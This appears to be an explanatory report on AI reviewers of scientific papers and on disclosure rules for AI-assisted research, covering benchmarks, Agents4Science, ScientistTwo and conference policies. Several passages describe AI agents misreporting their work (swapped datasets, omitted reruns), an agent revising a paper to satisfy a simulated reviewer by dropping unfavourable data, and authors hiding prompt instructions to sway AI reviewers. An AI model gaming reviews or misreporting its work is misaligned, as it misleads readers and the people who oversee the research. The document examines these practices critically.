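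The CMU team also found large differences between tools. On its benchmark of 78 papers, its own tool had a precision of 95.5%, meaning that nearly all of its comments met the benchmark's standard. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free tool that several developers use, had a precision of 59.8%. But the CMU tool made only 4.7 comments per paper on average, compared with 11.1 for Stanford's. That works out to about 4.5 good comments per paper from the CMU tool and 6.6 from Stanford's, so an author with time to sort through the comments might learn more from Stanford's tool.

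### Good comments and bad verdicts

*AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026), a Science News article, describes AI reviewers much less favorably. Its account and King and Worthington's result can both be true, because writing useful comments is a different task from deciding whether to accept a paper. King and Worthington compared comments, since RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal.

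In the shadow evaluation, the AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, but they listed the serious ones alongside many minor ones. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the tool was responding to poor work or would have rejected any paper, because they had no good paper to test it on. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the most lenient of the tools, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

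The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer illustrates the same problem with verdicts. Yamada and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as human reviewers, because both have a balanced accuracy of 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of conference-accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The human figures come from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, using one committee's decisions as the standard for the other's. The automated figures come from 2025 ICLR papers, which the model can't have seen in training.

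| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of papers the conference accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Accepted, of papers the conference rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

The averages match because the human committee and the Automated Reviewer made opposite errors. The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that had been rejected. Suppose these rates apply to 1,000 AI-generated papers, 100 of which a conference would accept. The Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of those 100 and 468 of the other 900, so only about 15% of the papers it accepted would meet the conference's standard. For a human committee, the share would be about 24%. The Automated Reviewer's rejections are more useful than its acceptances, since only about 4% of the papers it rejected would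 have met that standard.

The reviewer's leniency also depends on how its instructions are worded. In a smaller test, Yamada and colleagues added a positive instruction to the prompt, and the share of conference-rejected papers that the reviewer accepted rose from 45% to 88%. A negative instruction lowered the share to 18%, but the reviewer then rejected 41% of the papers that the conference had accepted. An author who hides instructions to the reviewer in a paper's text is trying to influence its decisions in a similar way.

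There are subtler ways to fool a reviewer than hidden instructions. A developer can privately give an AI reviewer one bad paper after another until it wrongly accepts one, just as an agent that tests enough false hypotheses will eventually find one that passes. Doing this to human reviewers would take many submissions, and an editor would probably notice. The rapidPeer study didn't test how AI reviewers cope with authors who gain from deceiving them, because the academics who sent in drafts wanted criticism and had nothing to gain from deception.

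Some faults, like those Luo and colleagues examined in their audit, are hard for any reviewer to find from the paper alone. For example, the overlap between training and test data in the workshop paper was in the code.

### Agents4Science 2025

In October 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems served as both first authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people submitted 315 papers, of which 253 were complete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every complete paper from 1 to 6. The organisers had adjusted the models' instructions beforehand so that the models' scores would match human scores on past ICLR papers. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 were each reviewed by a human expert who hadn't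 seen the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

The three models had the same instructions, but their average scores differed widely, at 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5 differed from the expert by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the paper's human reviewer suspected that the authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the positive results.

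A reviewer that raises every score by about the same amount does little harm when a conference only ranks papers, but it matters more when papers must reach a fixed threshold. If the threshold is an average of 4, a paper that got a 3 from both GPT-5 and Claude would still reach it if Gemini gave it a 6. The scores of different models were also only moderately correlated (0.48 on average), so the choice of reviewer affected the papers' ranking as well as their scores.

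The AI reviewers were still useful. All three noticed that one paper's abstract contradicted its results about which gene best predicted a disease's course, and one found a statistic that differed between the text and a table. A careful reader can find such faults in the paper itself. A separate program searched the web for every reference, and only 44% of the submissions had no problems. Another program detected attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers in two papers, and the organisers accepted neither.

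Human experts saw only the papers that the AI reviewers rated highly. The organisers could therefore learn which papers the AI reviewers had overrated, but not how many good ones they had rejected. To estimate that number, the organisers would have needed to send the experts a random sample of the other 174 papers.

Authors also had to state how much of the work AI had done. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances, which suggests that human help still mattered. However, the people who guided their systems more closely may also have been better researchers, so the guidance may not account for the whole difference.

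### AI scientists scored by AI reviewers

Google's ScientistTwo uses AI reviews to improve its papers before other AI reviewers score them. Nam and colleagues describe a simulated reviewer that criticises each draft and a rebuttal agent that designs and runs extra experiments in response. Another agent then decides whether the paper meets the standard of a leading conference, and can send the project back for changes to the idea itself. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave the finished papers a higher average score than it gave accepted papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. One paper that Nam and colleagues present as an example got 6.5 from that tool and 8.0 from another, ScholarPeer.

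The Stanford tool's leniency doesn't explain this result, because the tool scored the human papers too. But the comparison is unequal in two ways. ScientistTwo revises each paper until it passes a simulated review, and different AI reviewers may well favor similar papers, whereas most of the human authors were presumably writing for people. The system also writes a paper only if at least one of its ideas has beaten the published method, so its failures don't lower its average score.

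Revising for a reviewer can improve the research or just its appearance. Suppose the agent in the bicycle project submits its paper to a simulated reviewer, who objects that yesterday's rain made no difference in two of the three cities. The agent could test the effect in ten more cities, which would answer the objection. It could also remove the two cities from the paper, and a reviewer who saw only the new draft might be equally satisfied. ScientistTwo's extra experiments are the better kind of response, and its audit should catch some omissions like the removed cities, but you can't tell from the review score alone which kind of revision was made.

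Clear writing isn't always enough for a paper to pass AI review. Meng and colleagues used ScholarPeer, an AI reviewer that runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and can search the literature, to score papers by several systems. The papers scored highest for clarity and lowest for soundness, and ScholarPeer accepted none of the 15 papers by The AI Scientist v2. FARS's developers used an AI reviewer to compare its papers with those of six other systems. Only 1.8% of the FARS papers reached the reviewer's threshold for acceptance, and none of the other systems' papers did (*FARS*, 2026).

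Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, used three AI reviewers from different companies. The reviewers gave FARS papers average scores of 2.14 to 2.47 out of 5, and papers from four other systems between 1.00 and 1.87. But the other systems had to work from proposals that the company behind FARS had published, which may have given FARS an advantage.

Scores like these make it easy to compare systems, as long as nobody has tuned a system to raise its score. But a high score may not mean that experts would accept a paper. *MLReplicate* (2026) describes a small test of this, in which three people with research experience in machine learning reviewed each of ten AI-generated papers that had passed an automated review. They were markedly more critical than the automated reviewer, but they knew that every paper was AI-generated, which may have made them harsher. The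 ICLR workshop avoided this problem by mixing AI papers with human ones and not telling reviewers which were which.

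## Trust, disclosure and responsibility

No reviewer checks everything in a paper, so readers have to take some of it on trust. If an AI scientist system did most of the work, they can rely on the system's track record, on independent checks, or on the paper's human authors. In 2026 the main conferences and journals relied on the human authors, who had to answer for every error and often had to state how they used AI. These statements reveal little about where an idea came from, and some AI reviewers give papers lower scores for including them.

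### Relying on a tool and trusting a colleague

The bicycle company relies on a rain gauge. If tests show that the gauge reads 5% too low, an analyst can correct the figures without knowing anything else about it. The manager's trust in the analyst is different, because the manager can ask why the analyst left out certain days. An analyst who made up figures could also be fired, which is a good reason to check the figures before reporting them.

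Readers can't correct for an AI scientist system's errors as they would for a gauge's, because its error rate on new questions is mostly unknown. As Mo pointed out, the system also has no reputation to lose and may misreport its own work.

Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, argues that science needs people who answer for its claims. AI can produce far more ideas than anyone can test, so someone has to decide which ones deserve money and attention, and that depends on what people value. Tan thinks that even if AI became good at such decisions, nobody could hold it accountable for them. Tan concludes that people should choose the ideas, evaluate the results and take responsibility for publishing them. Tan helped build a website where scientists rate research ideas, and so has an interest in this conclusion.

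Track records and independent checks can often replace this kind of trust. A signature is only indirect evidence for a claim. It counts because someone with a reputation at stake has probably checked the claim, so it is much weaker evidence if the signer didn't check. A scientist who signs a report by Kosmos without reading any of the code accepts the blame for errors but gives readers little further reason to believe the report.

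Even with checks, someone has to correct the paper if the rain effect turns out to be false after the company has changed its maintenance schedule. Someone may also have to explain why the company paid for this study instead of one on injuries. Tan's argument is therefore stronger when applied to choosing and correcting research than to deciding whether to believe it.

### What researchers check and what they won't delegate

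In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, think aloud in 60- to 90-minute sessions as they explored the literature and looked for research questions. The participants used Research Rabbit, which finds related papers through citation networks, and Elicit, which summarises and combines papers.

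Eight participants repeatedly checked names, publication years and citations. One read abstracts to make sure the tool hadn't made something up or taken it out of context. Another compared the number of data points and the error bars in a plot with those in earlier projects. A neuroscience student pointed out that a real citation can still be unrelated to the subject.

Participants did much of this checking because the tools were opaque. Nine were concerned that they couldn't see which sources a tool searched or how it chose among them. One couldn't tell why the tool had added particular papers after a search. A user who doesn't know why a tool got one answer right has little basis for predicting whether the next will be right, and 11 participants said they had to keep re-establishing their trust. Participants did say that the tools helped them find papers faster, but Gautam and Choi didn't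 measure how much of the time saved was then spent on checking.

Nine participants insisted on making the central judgements themselves, such as whether a source was relevant or a claim correct. One, who studies misinformation, refused to use AI to formulate research questions or hypotheses. Ten used AI only for supporting tasks, such as organising and summarising papers. Many of these researchers therefore kept for themselves the work that an AI scientist system does first, though one had used chatbots to look for gaps in the literature.

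Some participants also judged papers by whether they knew the authors' earlier work. This is a sensible shortcut, but it is less useful for a paper by an AI scientist system, whose base model may have changed since its previous paper.

The study had few participants, so it is better evidence of how researchers handle opacity than of how common each habit is. Larger surveys tend to ask about AI in general. In one survey of more than 1,600 researchers, which Gautam and Choi cite, over half were increasingly worried about over-reliance, bias and fraud. A scientist could have these worries and still believe a particular AI-generated finding that others had confirmed.

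### How labels change ratings

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, tested how labels affect trust in the abstracts of machine-learning papers. Their 69 readers, all familiar with the field, saw the original abstract, a version edited by a small language model, or one the model wrote from the full paper. Half the readers knew which kind they were reading, and the others had to guess. The table gives the average trust ratings on a scale from −2 to 2.

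| Abstract | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by people, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Readers who had to guess the source recognised only 3 of 33 AI-written abstracts, and their trust wasn't significantly above neutral for any version. Readers who knew the source trusted the human-written and edited abstracts more than the guessing readers did, but trusted the AI-written ones about the same. Having to guess may have made people suspicious, so the experiment doesn't show that readers trust a labelled abstract more than they would trust one if they never thought about AI. Humans also did the research behind every abstract, so the labels described only the writing.

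In another experiment, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), reviewers voted on abstracts without knowing their source, and AI-generated text made no difference to acceptance. But reviewers who know that AI ran the experiments may react differently from those who only read AI-written text.

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested how disclosing AI use affects the ratings AI reviewers give. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement about AI use. One version stated that no AI was used. Others stated that AI had helped with writing, code or research, or that an agent had planned and run the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme version stated that AI had done everything. The table shows how the last two statements changed the ratings of five language models on a ten-point scale, compared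 with the statement that no AI was used. Each model either gave a rating straight away or wrote a review first.

| AI reviewer | Agent, rating only | Agent, after review | AI did everything, rating only | AI did everything, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 | −0.51 |
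| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.43 |

Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings. The agent statement significantly lowered the ratings from Sonnet, Argon and Jev, a sixth reviewer that outputs probabilities instead of text. The statement that AI did everything lowered every reviewer's ratings, but Flash's penalty shrank from more than four points to half a point when it wrote a review first.

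That last statement was also the only description of AI use that didn't end with the authors taking responsibility. Some of the penalty may therefore be because nobody took responsibility, rather than because AI did the work. Repeating the experiment with a sentence accepting responsibility added to that statement would help separate the two effects.

Small rating penalties for disclosing AI work can still change acceptance decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on a single AI reviewer's ratings. When one accepted paper disclosed an agent's work, the reviewers with significant penalties rejected it 8 to 18 percentage points more often than when they reread it without the disclosure. Real conferences combine several reviews, which could weaken the effect.

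Leysen and colleagues consider the penalty a bias, because reviewers should judge the data and code, whoever produced them. That would be convincing if reviewers could examine everything, but when they see only the paper, an agent's involvement is relevant, since agents have swapped datasets and left reruns out of their reports. A fair discount would depend on how often such faults occur, and these reviewers had no such figure. Their penalties for the same statement also ranged from almost nothing to half a point, and those penalties can't all be right.

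The experiment doesn't show how people would react. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

### The rules in 2026

The NeurIPS main-track handbook (2026) states that agents and language models cannot be authors, because authors take responsibility for the work. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* limits authorship to individuals who made a significant contribution, which presumably means people. In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. According to Journal Metrics, the committee rules out AI authors and requires authors to disclose AI use at submission. Agents4Science was an exception, with AI systems as first authors.

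Disclosure requirements vary more. NeurIPS requires authors to describe AI use in carrying out the method only if that use is an important, original or non-standard part of the approach. As coding agents become standard, this rule could lead to less disclosure. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* is stricter. Every paper must have a section on AI use, and authors must disclose whether AI proposed or refined hypotheses, designed experiments or interpreted results. For brainstorming and finding research topics, disclosure is recommended but not required.

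ICLR's policy treats a substantial falsehood or plagiarism by a language model as the authors' own violation, which may lead to rejection. If a model takes its method from an earlier paper without citing it, the authors are responsible even if they had never heard of that paper. This gives them a reason to search the literature before they submit, though it may seem harsh.

arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, bans authors for one year if their submissions contain incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, such as made-up references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the policy in May 2026, explaining that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). A made-up reference is good evidence that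 the authors were careless. The results may still be correct, but readers were relying on the authors' care to trust the rest of the paper.

Experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban also works best against obvious carelessness, because an author who fixes the references but never reads the code is much harder to catch.

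### What a disclosure leaves out

In the bicycle project, the authors could write that they used AI to propose hypotheses, write code and interpret results, and that they reviewed all of it. That statement would seem to satisfy ICLR's rule, but it would be the same whether the model proposed one idea or thirty, and whether the authors chose the rain hypothesis before or after seeing the results. Readers also wouldn't learn which papers the model had read or how its earlier ideas had turned out. These facts affect how much the result is worth, and readers would need the run record to find most of them.

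The line between generating hypotheses and brainstorming is also unclear. When the base model lists a dozen ideas about bicycle hires, it is doing both, so an author could call the rain idea brainstorming and feel free to leave it out.

Existing disclosures of AI use mostly concern matters other than research ideas. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Proposing hypotheses averaged 3.54, one of the highest scores, while editing for readability was among the lowest. Respondents wanted more disclosure when people had been less involved. But of 12,577 disclosure statements in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, 96.5% mentioned editing. A statement that the model had no part in the ideas or methods appeared word for word in 95 papers. It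 may have been true of some of them, but such boilerplate is weak evidence of how any particular paper's ideas were produced.

ICLR's requirement for 2027 seems to have produced more informative statements. Leysen and colleagues read 160 of them and found 24 that described AI doing research largely on its own. Other statements remained vague, with phrases such as "research development".

Some policies require more disclosure, such as the medical journal PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which requires the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool's version when AI generates research results. ICLR requires more of reviewers than of authors. Under its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who use a language model to write or edit a review must also submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model. If authors had to do the same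 for their hypotheses, readers could see whether the rain idea came from the manager's remark about the weather or first appeared in the model's reply.

### Reasons to hide AI use

If disclosure lowers a paper's chances, authors have a reason to stay silent. Suppose a paper has a 50% chance of acceptance if its authors hide an agent's work and 42% if they disclose it. If the conference catches and rejects a share d of the papers that hide AI use, hiding it gives an acceptance chance of

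0.5 × (1 − d)

This falls below 42% only when d is more than 16%. Banning those who are caught would make a lower detection rate sufficient, but a ban can't deter anyone if the rate is close to zero.

Undisclosed AI use already seems common. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate that in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Some researchers may fear that disclosure would lower their ratings, but Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which some didn't disclose AI use because they considered it appropriate or normal.

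The position paper track of NeurIPS (2026), which publishes arguments rather than experiments, tried to discourage authors from denying AI use. It allowed AI in the research but required people to write most of the text, and it checked submissions with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written passages. The organisers generally took action when Pangram flagged at least 80% of a paper. The threshold was 50% for authors who had denied using AI or hadn't declared it, and 22 of the track's 178 rejections were on these grounds. For 123 other papers, the organisers asked for version histories showing that the content came before the AI's edits.

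A lower threshold for those who deny AI use is a good way to reward honesty, but it depends on detecting that use. *An analysis of AI-generated content*, which also used Pangram, notes that the program measures writing style and can't directly show whether AI helped with other parts of the research. If the bicycle company's analyst rewrote the rain hypothesis by hand, no text detector could show that a model had proposed it.

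Conferences could also keep disclosure from lowering a paper's review scores. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences require the disclosure statement but consider not showing it to AI reviewers. Reviewers would then lose a useful warning about work they can't fully check. A conference could avoid this by revealing the statement only after reviewers have scored the paper, and using it to decide which accepted papers to audit. Authors might still hide an agent's work to avoid the audit.
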